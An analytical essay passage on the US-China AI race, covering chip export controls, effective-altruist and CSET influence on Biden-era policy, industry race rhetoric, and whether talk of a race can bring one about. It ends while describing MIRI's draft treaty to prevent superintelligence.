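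However, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, which is longer than the lead of several months that Anthropic estimated in May. If China kept up its pace, a delay that long would use up the entire lead that Anthropic hoped to have by 2028. Anthropic's complaints about distillation suggest one reason China might slow down too. If Chinese labs make much of their progress by copying American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy. They would still get closer, but they might find it hard to pass the American labs. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down.

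In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei gives too little evidence that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard asks which capabilities count, how large a lead must be, and why models should matter more than factories, energy and engineers. Ding's evidence that technologies spread slowly is some reason to take these questions seriously. The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for shutting China out of AI governance. It overlooked his call for global coordination, though he did want to restrict China's access to chips first.

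The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to start discussing loss of control and the pace of development at their September meeting. It didn't expect a treaty, but thought not trying would be more foolish than trying. Trying early has little downside, and America doesn't need to wait for a two-year lead. In November, Amodei followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation.

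### Chip controls without a race

The United States can also stay ahead by slowing China down with chip controls. A lead is supposed to allow American companies to be cautious, and they give up some of that caution if they rush to gain it. Chip controls don't require any of them to skip a test. Scott Alexander's figures support this approach. He estimates that modest safety rules would barely reduce a ten-to-one American advantage in compute, but that the chip sales under discussion would have cut it to two to one.

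Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor America could control. After DeepSeek produced a strong model cheaply, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls had become more important, though many people took the model as a sign that they had failed. Anthropic's later paper supports his view by arguing that better algorithms multiply the value of a company's chips, so they help companies with more chips more, and that finding such algorithms also takes a lot of compute.

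Ding warns that the controls may push China to build its own advanced chips and rearrange its supply chains so that future controls don't work. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls began. That is true, but the controls could still have made those programmes more urgent. Which consideration matters more depends mainly on how soon AI transforms military power. If that happens within three years, China probably can't build a competitive chip industry in time. If it takes ten years or longer, the controls may give the United States a short lead but leave it with a rival that no longer needs American chips. People who share the same opinion of the CCP can disagree about this.

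### Who profits from a lead

Several defenders of an American lead stand to make money from it. Lawfare reported that when Aschenbrenner published his essay, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis. A course page from Aalborg University later put the fund at more than $1.5 billion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race, preparing to go public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Restrictions on cheap Chinese competitors would help Anthropic, and a general slowdown would also help whichever company was ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

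These interests don't refute the argument. An investor who expected AGI by 2027 would put his money into it, so the fund is also a sign that Aschenbrenner believes what he wrote. Anthropic has given up some revenue for its position on China. Chhabra told the senators that the company refuses customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in China. Many of the argument's opponents also have money at stake, since chip-makers lose sales when Washington tightens the controls.

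The conflict of interest matters most for claims that only the company can check, such as Anthropic's claim about the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, where the evidence is in its own records. Prosecutors, by contrast, will have to prove the Supermicro charges in court.

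## Did effective-altruist money and people shape American policy towards China?

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the best American AI chips, and some critics hold effective altruists responsible. Jacob Davis wrote two articles about their influence for the socialist magazine Jacobin. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, "key players" in the decision, but allowed that the rules might not be their direct product. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024) went further and claimed that the export controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded.

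The earlier version is closer to the truth. People from CSET helped design the controls and had argued for similar ones before joining the government. But they worked for a president who already wanted to be tough on China, and they used legal tools that Trump's first administration had tried out.

### From CSET to the White House

Open Philanthropy supported CSET from its founding, when Jason Matheny ran it. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the fullest account of what followed, draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It names five people who moved from CSET or the National Security Commission on AI into the Biden administration.

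| Person | Earlier work | Place in the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Research on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; member of the commission; head of CSET | White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET reports on chip controls | National Security Council |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET reports on chip controls | White House technology adviser |
| Saif Khan | CSET reports on chip controls | National Security Council |
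| Chris McGuire | State Department; research for the commission | National Security Council |

Matheny is the easiest to connect with effective altruism's ideas, since he had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. For the others, the evidence mostly shows a link to effective-altruist funding. A researcher can take a salary from a think tank without sharing its donors' philosophy, and McGuire spent a decade as a civil servant.

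Matheny and Khan had both publicly called for controls on chip technology. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to back multilateral controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. In March 2021 Khan recommended chip controls to the Senate so that democracies would stay ahead, though he also wanted to look for ways to work with China and avoid a race to the bottom.

Once in office, the group turned these ideas into a plan, with the backing of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra played a key part in designing the plan and brought four departments together to support it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, said CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the question. Transformer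 reports that WIRED also credited the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. This is good evidence of influence, because the same people proposed the policy, took jobs with authority over it and then carried it out.

The evidence about the money is weaker. Open Philanthropy helped fund researchers who worked out a detailed policy before anyone in power asked for one, which may have mattered a great deal. But none of these accounts reports that the foundation asked for export controls, or that anyone at CSET changed their views to please it. The Wire China covers the whole story but mentions neither Open Philanthropy nor effective altruism. Its sources may have thought the connection unimportant, or its reporters may not have asked about it.

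Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND don't explain the 2022 controls well either. Biden had approved them by early 2022, when Matheny was still at the White House. Matheny took over RAND later that year.

Politico's reporting on funded fellows, which is sometimes added to the case, provides little evidence about who made policy on China. As Lazzaro (2023) summarised it for Fortune, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Fellowship's parent organisation had started with $2.9 million from the foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. These placements gave the fellows plenty of access, but Politico published its report a year after the chip controls. Its complaint,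 as an EA Forum user described it in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, was that the fellows might favour big AI companies or worry about the wrong risks.

### Other reasons for the controls

Trump's first administration had already targeted China's chip industry. In 2019 it stopped Huawei from buying American technology without a licence. This didn't work well, because companies argued that goods made outside America were not American exports. In 2020 the administration therefore used an obscure provision called the foreign direct product rule, which let it control goods made anywhere in the world with American technology. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chip-maker, and pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

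McGuire told The Wire China that his side had found a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and that Trump's officials had shown they had the tools to use it. So CSET's alumni did not have to invent either the target or the method. Officials had also told them to start on equipment controls during the transition, before Biden took office. Biden wanted the chip rules to be narrow, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally.

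Officials publicly gave military reasons for the policy. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that AI will drive the future of military operations. In one of the rules, officials warned that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Davis thought this language could have come straight from a CSET paper, but it could just as easily have come from the Pentagon. The passage he quoted doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

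Events also affected the timing of the controls. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100 chip, which was about to enter full production. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises, firing missiles into the surrounding sea. A former official said the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly but were not the reason for the controls.

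The commission's 2021 report, which called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, was partly the work of the same people, since Matheny was a member and McGuire led research there. It is therefore only partly an independent explanation, even though Congress created the commission. The commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, is harder to classify. Davis counted him among the longtermists, and readers debated this on the EA Forum in *Linkpost*. One pointed to his warnings about AI and his foundation's grants to effective altruist organisations. Another replied that many people have given such warnings without being longtermists. Schmidt had also run Google, and a technology executive could want the government to spend more on AI without being a longtermist.

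In September 2022 Sullivan went further than the commission, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The rules that followed in October covered powerful chips and the equipment for making them. Allen called the rules a landmark in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Transformer says they also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, but The Wire China lists only chips and equipment for 2022. Matheny had asked for multilateral controls, but the administration acted alone. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow three months later.

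Without CSET, the Biden administration would probably still have tightened the controls on equipment, because Trump's officials had begun that work and both parties in Congress wanted more of it. The think tank's people may have made the most difference to the ban on AI chips. The Wire China describes the ban as an extension of the original plan, and Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis called it one of the biggest surprises. Singling out AI chips makes most sense to people who expect AI to matter more than other technologies. Many people at CSET expected that, but by 2022 so did many at the Pentagon.

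The Washington Examiner notes that national-security hawks and effective altruists tend to agree about export controls. This makes it hard to credit or blame either group, since a policy both wanted is equally good evidence of either group's influence.

### Fear of AGI in the Biden White House

Transformer reports that the fear of China reaching AGI first partly drove the controls from the start, and that it grew among senior officials after ChatGPT came out. They took up the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would dominate. These ideas had circulated among AI-safety researchers for years. It is easier to believe that the AI-safety community influenced how officials thought than that Open Philanthropy influenced the wording of a rule. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the change earlier, to 2021 and 2022, when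 a general worry about misuse of AI became a worry about China in particular.

The administration then expanded the controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned the A800 and H800, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first rules, and extended the restrictions to the foreign branches of companies based in China. Commerce had proposed letting Nvidia sell something close to the A800, but the other departments and the White House refused. In December 2024 Commerce restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. In its last days the administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system for controlling chip sales. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), this was partly because officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the most capable systems if AI was going to be the central strategic technology.

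China hawks, as well as people who feared AGI, pushed for tighter export controls. In 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review that accused the Commerce Department's export bureau of too often putting companies' profits before national security. Each time China found a way round the rules, he and other hawks had a new reason to ask for stricter ones.

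### *When the Chips Are Down*

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim put more of the blame on companies. Their April 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to win support for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's article in Transformer, based largely on the paper, covers 2017 to spring 2026 and draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, submissions to the government, earlier press reports and comments from China specialists.

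Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A sceptic could therefore say that blaming Silicon Valley serves the foundation's interests. Liu names the foundation and its grantees, but writes far more about companies.

| Actor | What it told Washington | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had an AGI Manhattan Project | Billions of dollars in government funding |
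| Meta | In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind China | Less regulation |
| Palantir and Scale AI | The country that leads in military AI will win | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

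The OpenAI example is the most damaging. According to the New Yorker, whose report Liu cites, one official later concluded that the Manhattan Project story "was just being used as a sales pitch". In its 2025 comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for policies ranging from more data centres to weaker copyright rules.

The defence companies did well in this period. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one for $249 million. But this sequence of events doesn't prove that Palantir influenced policy, and it would be unfair to demand such proof only from Jacobin. The Pentagon wanted AI for its own reasons, and in 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, was already asking technology companies to help.

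The AI Now Institute (2025), which has no obvious reason to protect effective altruists, also blames industry. It told Congress that when it first wrote about the "AI arms race" in 2019, the most vocal people on the subject came mainly from technology companies and the defence establishment.

That explains the race story better than it explains the chip controls, because the companies with the most to lose fought the controls. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three largest American makers of chip equipment, hired a well-known lobbyist and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. Nvidia resisted almost any limit, and China's share of its revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024. Silicon Valley is unlikely to have pushed Washington to adopt a policy that lost some of America's most valuable companies so much business. The influence of the former CSET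 researchers explains the controls better than lobbying does.

### Whether effective altruists wanted to beat China

Prompted by Davis's first article, the EA Forum's *Linkpost* asked effective altruists an awkward question: how can their movement work for AI safety in ways that raise tensions between the United States and China when it also wants to prevent a great-power war? Some members answer that the movement never wanted a race, but others remember it differently.

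The argument came up again in late 2024, after a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. In discussions under posts by Ben West, a long-time member of the movement, one participant said the commission had clearly not listened to effective altruists, since the overwhelming majority of people working on AI safety thought arms races were bad. Another shared a rumour, which they gave about a 50 per cent chance of being true, that much of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years and that some of its leaders basically agreed with Aschenbrenner about China.

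A third participant thought that "we need to beat China" had been the mainstream position just before ChatGPT came out, and cited an essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander had asked readers whether they would rather see superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He raised this as an obstacle to slowing down and didn't call for a race, but a politician could easily have missed the difference. Another participant didn't remember the hawkish view as mainstream, and suggested that it depended on which effective altruists one knew. People who expected to lose control of any superintelligence had little reason to care who built it.

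Nobody in the discussion had counted anything, and people tend to remember their own friends' opinions. Alexander's essay shows that an influential writer took the China argument seriously, but it doesn't show how many people agreed with him.

Participants also disagreed about CSET's record. One recalled that under Matheny it was known for calming people down, and that it had debunked exaggerated claims about Chinese AI because false fears made an arms race more likely. Another answered that the export controls were a central example of hawkishness, since everything he or she had written about them concerned beating China. Both accounts could be true, because someone can think that China is further behind than Washington believes and also want to keep it there. Defenders of the controls added that they set China back without speeding up American AI. That matters to someone who fears AGI,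 but it gave Chinese officials little reason to feel reassured.

Contrary to Jacobin's story, one participant thought most of the policy people had become hawkish after they moved to Washington, where people are penalized for seeming friendly to China. The penalty is greater for those who also say that AI will be enormously powerful, because listeners immediately ask why America shouldn't get it first. If this is right, Washington influenced effective altruists at least as much as they influenced it. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a commenter likewise saw a gap between the wider movement and its influential members in Washington.

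Another commenter there judged the AI-safety movement more harshly, arguing that it had always told people superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it should not have been surprised when some of them ignored the warnings and decided to build it first. Spreading that belief may be the community's largest influence on American policy, and it didn't depend on anyone at Open Philanthropy disliking China.

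### Race language for looser controls

After Trump returned to office in 2025, people who disagreed with almost everything CSET's alumni had done also spoke of a race. In May, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote, "TO WIN THE AI RACE, THE BIDEN AI DIFFUSION RULE MUST GO." Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. He also opposed the safety movement's rules for AI.

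Others made the same case. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accepted a ban on sales to the Chinese military but called the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warned that badly explained controls could push other countries from American to Chinese suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chip-making, which, if true, would leave little for the controls to protect. McGuire disputes Huang's claim at length in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

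Some of these arguments are reasonable. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the diffusion rule at the Pentagon, told The Wire China that the more American technology is abroad, the more of it will end up in China, but that strict limits leave gaps in the market for Chinese companies to fill. Members of Trump's administration disagreed about how big those gaps were. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Two months later Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export.

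The official purpose of the controls changed as well. Biden's officials had always said the controls were for national security. In May 2025 Trump's administration restricted the sale of chip-design software to China in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July when some supplies resumed. In August it reversed its own ban on selling China Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, said the military argument for controls had always been "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real contest was economic.

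Many of the specialists had gone by then. In April Trump dismissed David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the White House later closed his department, which had played a key part in designing the controls under Biden. The Commerce Department's export bureau lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Feith has since criticised the drift in policy and enforcement. Khan, also out of government, said that selling China unlimited numbers of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would amount to cancelling the policy he had helped to design. CSET's alumni had been influential because they held the right government jobs, and their influence shrank quickly when they lost them.

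Congress has tried to restore some of the limits. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026, and that the Chip Security Act, which would make companies check that their AI chips stay where they are authorised to be, was also moving forward. The administration's record is mixed. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened American chip controls, but The Wire China reports that in August 2025 it also issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences before shipping chip-making equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries.

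It has also restricted exports of American AI itself. McGuire told ChinaTalk in 2026 that it was not enforcing the Biden administration's controls on exporting AI models. Instead, it had sent Anthropic a private letter limiting foreigners' access to one of its models, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic, which had to apply the limit to its customers, had earlier campaigned for tighter controls on Chinese companies.

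## Can talk of a race bring one about?

By 2025, people who wanted tighter chip controls and people who wanted looser ones both said America was in a race. Some critics think such talk could help start one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises a set of essays from Cambridge, whose contributors think the framing's accuracy matters less than its potential to be self-fulfilling.

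Talk of a race could start one if an American official said that China was racing to build AGI, and Congress responded by funding a faster American programme and dropping rules that might slow it down. Chinese leaders might then conclude that America meant to get ahead for good, and start a programme of their own. American officials would cite that programme as proof that they had been right. This is the security dilemma again, except that it starts with a statement that may be false when the official makes it.

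*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners on safety or states coming into conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides for a later talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add a third worry, about what happens if somebody wins. The narrative can do harm even if no race follows, because a legislature can drop a safety rule out of fear of a Chinese project that doesn't exist.

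Whether talk can start a race depends on what the two countries want. In a prisoner's dilemma each country races anyway, so a speech about China changes nothing. In the trust dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end with, a speech can start a race. Suppose America thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China will hold back. On their payoffs, holding back is then worth 2.5 to America and racing is worth 2. If an alarming report lowers the estimate to 20 per cent, holding back is worth 1 and racing 1.4, so America races. China notices, lowers its own estimate and races as well, although at the start only America's opinion of China had changed. Each country gets 1 when it could have had 5 if both had held back, so talk can start only a race that both would have preferred to avoid.

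Effective altruists have known about this danger for some time. The EA Forum's reference entry *AI race* warns that it may be dangerous for public leaders and intellectuals to describe AI development as winner-take-all.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. The top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and Reuters printed the claim without questioning it.

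Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about the politics of AI, searched the report for evidence of this and found none. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where the commission recommends that America build it. Helberg didn't reply to Lovely's request for comment.

Lovely also found basic mistakes. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model when it is a company. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans and also as AI that surpasses the sharpest humans at every task. The inconsistent definition is the most serious mistake, because it would leave Congress unable to tell whether such a programme had succeeded.

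Lovely's own evidence about China is fairly thin. He points out that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, only slightly more than market analysts were forecasting by 2024. That looks like ordinary industrial policy, but one reader objected that a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Beijing privately wanted seven years later. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing was itself fairly convincing evidence that it wasn't. But he had just shown that the commission didn't know the subject well, which weakens any conclusion drawn from what it failed to find.

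He is right about the burden of proof, because anyone who asks for a wartime programme to beat a rival should be able to show that the rival is competing. The recommendation's effect is harder to judge, since the commission can only advise. Helberg went on to a senior post in Trump's State Department, and Transformer notes that he is an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir. In July 2025 Trump wrote in the foreword to his AI Action Plan that competitors were racing to exploit AI and that America needed "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports. This resembles the commission's view, but plenty of other people around Trump thought the same.

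A Chinese official could easily have mistaken the recommendation for American policy. Americans make the same mistake when they read a Chinese institute's white paper as Politburo policy.

### The missile gap

Lovely compares the commission's report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defence officials and hawkish politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a huge American build-up. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* also uses American fears from those years as a warning about AI.

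Later events fit the theory of a self-fulfilling prophecy even better. The United States was ahead when it feared a Soviet lead, but during the 1960s the Soviet Union built more than a thousand of these missiles and caught up. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including having to back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so even in this case nobody can say how much of the build-up the false claim caused.

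The missile gap was a mistake about how many weapons existed, which satellites could correct by photographing the launch sites. The comparison with AI fails in an important way, because the commission's claim is mostly about what China's leaders intend, and photographs of data centres are only weak evidence of that. On capabilities, today's hawks have a better case than those of the 1950s, because the Chinese models are real, and the best are months behind the American ones. But the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the myth by boasting about missiles he didn't have, and Xi has made no such boasts about AGI.

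A closer match came in November 2024, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said America was facing a "compute gap." The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States had five times as many advanced AI chips as China that year.

### Race talk against regulation

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Invoking China has had more mixed results on AI rules.

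| Proposal | The argument about China | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California's safety-testing bill (2024) | It would "let China take the lead on AI" | The governor vetoed it |
| Keeping Biden's executive order on AI (2025) | It held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same | Trump revoked the order |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Without the ban, America would lose to China | The House passed it, but it did not become law |
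| A voluntary federal review of new models (2026) | It might cost America its lead | Trump postponed it, then signed an order within two weeks |

Opponents of regulation won in California, but Governor Gavin Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky. David Sacks cited DeepSeek's new model to defend the end of Biden's order after Trump had revoked it, so that argument can't have caused the decision. The ban on state laws failed even though its supporters invoked China.

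The review of new models is the best evidence that race talk can affect policy, because the president gave the reason himself. On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and reports him saying that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

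The order Trump postponed was mild. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), companies would have voluntarily given the government their most advanced models 14 to 90 days before release, so that federal agencies could look for security risks. Biden's order had required companies to share their test results. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* cites a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pushed for the delay, and says people in the industry feared the order would hurt profits. Competition with China may have been Trump's real reason for postponing the order, or just a better one to give in public.

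Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported on 2 June that a new order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models. If accounts of the earlier draft are accurate, fear of losing to China delayed the order by less than two weeks and may have helped shorten the maximum review from 90 days to 30. This effect is much smaller than headlines in May suggested.

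Race talk can also make cooperation with China harder to discuss. After Senator Bernie Sanders held his panel with two Chinese scholars in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said Sanders and others were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Samm Sacks told Semafor that Chinese state media usually take up arguments Americans are already having. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Yet by then the government was considering official talks with China on AI, with Bessent in charge, so the attacks on Sanders hadn't ruled out discussion of the subject.

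Semafor also mentions a WIRED report that a group backed by people in the technology industry had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. The payments are evidence that somebody thought it worth paying to spread fear of China, but not that viewers believed the videos or that any politician changed a vote because of them.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether dropping the rules would help them. He argues that it can't give a country a lasting lead, because the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. An opponent of regulation could conclude from the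 same figures that a country with such a small lead must not slow down at all.

Abiri's stronger argument is that good rules needn't slow companies much. The research he cites is mostly about environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. Scott Alexander's estimates suggest the same for modest AI safety rules. Abiri goes too far when he says that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD, since both companies also needed cheap batteries and government subsidies. But one can reject the Regulation Sacrifice without denying the rivalry. Lawfare published a similar argument, that American superiority in AI has some value but is no reason to stop weighing the costs and benefits of each rule.

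### What people in China heard

There is much less evidence that American talk has changed anything in China. The most direct evidence comes from Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting brought up the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance. The participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

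This is what one would expect if talk of a race were self-reinforcing. Someone in Beijing who wants to make companies slow down and test their models has to explain why China should do so while the United States has announced that it intends to dominate. Advocates of guardrails in China are also well placed to know what arguments they face. But the remark is second-hand, comes from one unnamed person, and was made as soon as the plan was published, before anyone could have seen its effects. Two months later, Chinese authorities still added loss of control to the principles in their safety guidance, though they might have gone further without the plan.

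China's reactions to American policy are easier to see than its reactions to American talk of a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's response, and expects a cornered China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly even around Taiwan. Beijing would presumably object to chip controls even if no American called AI a race.

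Talk of a race still matters if it makes such measures easier to pass, but that effect is hard to detect. CSET's *Mainframes* analysed the rhetorical frames in 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. A study like that can show how often writers describe AI as a race, but not whether reading those articles led officials in Beijing to ask for bigger budgets.

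### The rivalry behind the rhetoric

Defenders of the race framing reply that the two countries would be rivals whatever anyone said. They disagree about Taiwan, compete for the same markets and plan for war with each other. American alarm about Chinese AI also began with a plan that China's State Council published in 2017. That year Vladimir Putin said whoever led in AI would rule the world. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), from a Washington think tank, quotes his remark as an example of a view that had become common in many capitals, and warns that the arms-race narrative brings new risks. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* blames both governments for statements and plans that encouraged the idea that one country's gain was the other's loss.

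Kyle Chan told Congress that AGI wasn't Beijing's goal, but he also said that China was "running several different AI races" and that the United States should respond with export controls, help with building data centres and support for open models. Someone can therefore reject the claim that China is racing to AGI and still think America has to compete. Even if American politicians stopped talking about a race, Alibaba would still want to sell more AI than its competitors.

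Keeping quiet would also be dangerous if Beijing did start a national programme to build AGI. American officials would need to tell the public, who would be more likely to believe them if earlier officials hadn't made the same claim without evidence.

The theory that talk of a race is self-fulfilling has a bigger problem. American companies and officials have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, yet the people who worry most about this talk also say that China isn't racing to superintelligence. They can answer that AGI became a common worry in Washington only after ChatGPT, and that China hasn't had enough chips for a vast project even if it wanted one. Both points are fair, but they make the theory hard to test. If China started racing next year, the cause could be American rhetoric, better Chinese chips, or progress in AI that persuaded Beijing that people in San Francisco were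 right about superintelligence.

Talk of a race affects American policy regardless of how China reacts. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury's answer to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Soon after his summit with Xi, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If the Treasury is wrong about China, the United States is needlessly giving up a chance to make AI safer. Chinese officials can also infer from these statements that the Americans won't hold back.

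## What does a two-country picture leave out?

Nearly four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. In arguments about the AI race, they mostly appear as bystanders, customers or a prize. In May 2025 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing that the winner would be the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes him and describes how the US government and American companies were pressing other governments to choose between American and Chinese technology.

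Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, complain of similar neglect in research on catastrophic risk. All three belong to the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, and think misaligned AI could plausibly cause a global catastrophe. They object to the assumption that "global south countries can only have a marginal role" in preventing one. Their evidence includes a 2023 hiring round in which Open Philanthropy preferred specialists in the AI policy of the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. This is weak evidence of bias, because a funder has good reason to hire people who understand the places where the labs are. But a movement with few members in poor countries is also less likely to notice what it has left out.

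### How AI-safety writers treat other countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be made safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect most countries to join the treaty once they understand the danger. The coalition could offer countries that don't join security and access to AI, or threaten them with sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that, if other methods fail, states may carry out limited cyber or military attacks on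 facilities developing superintelligence.

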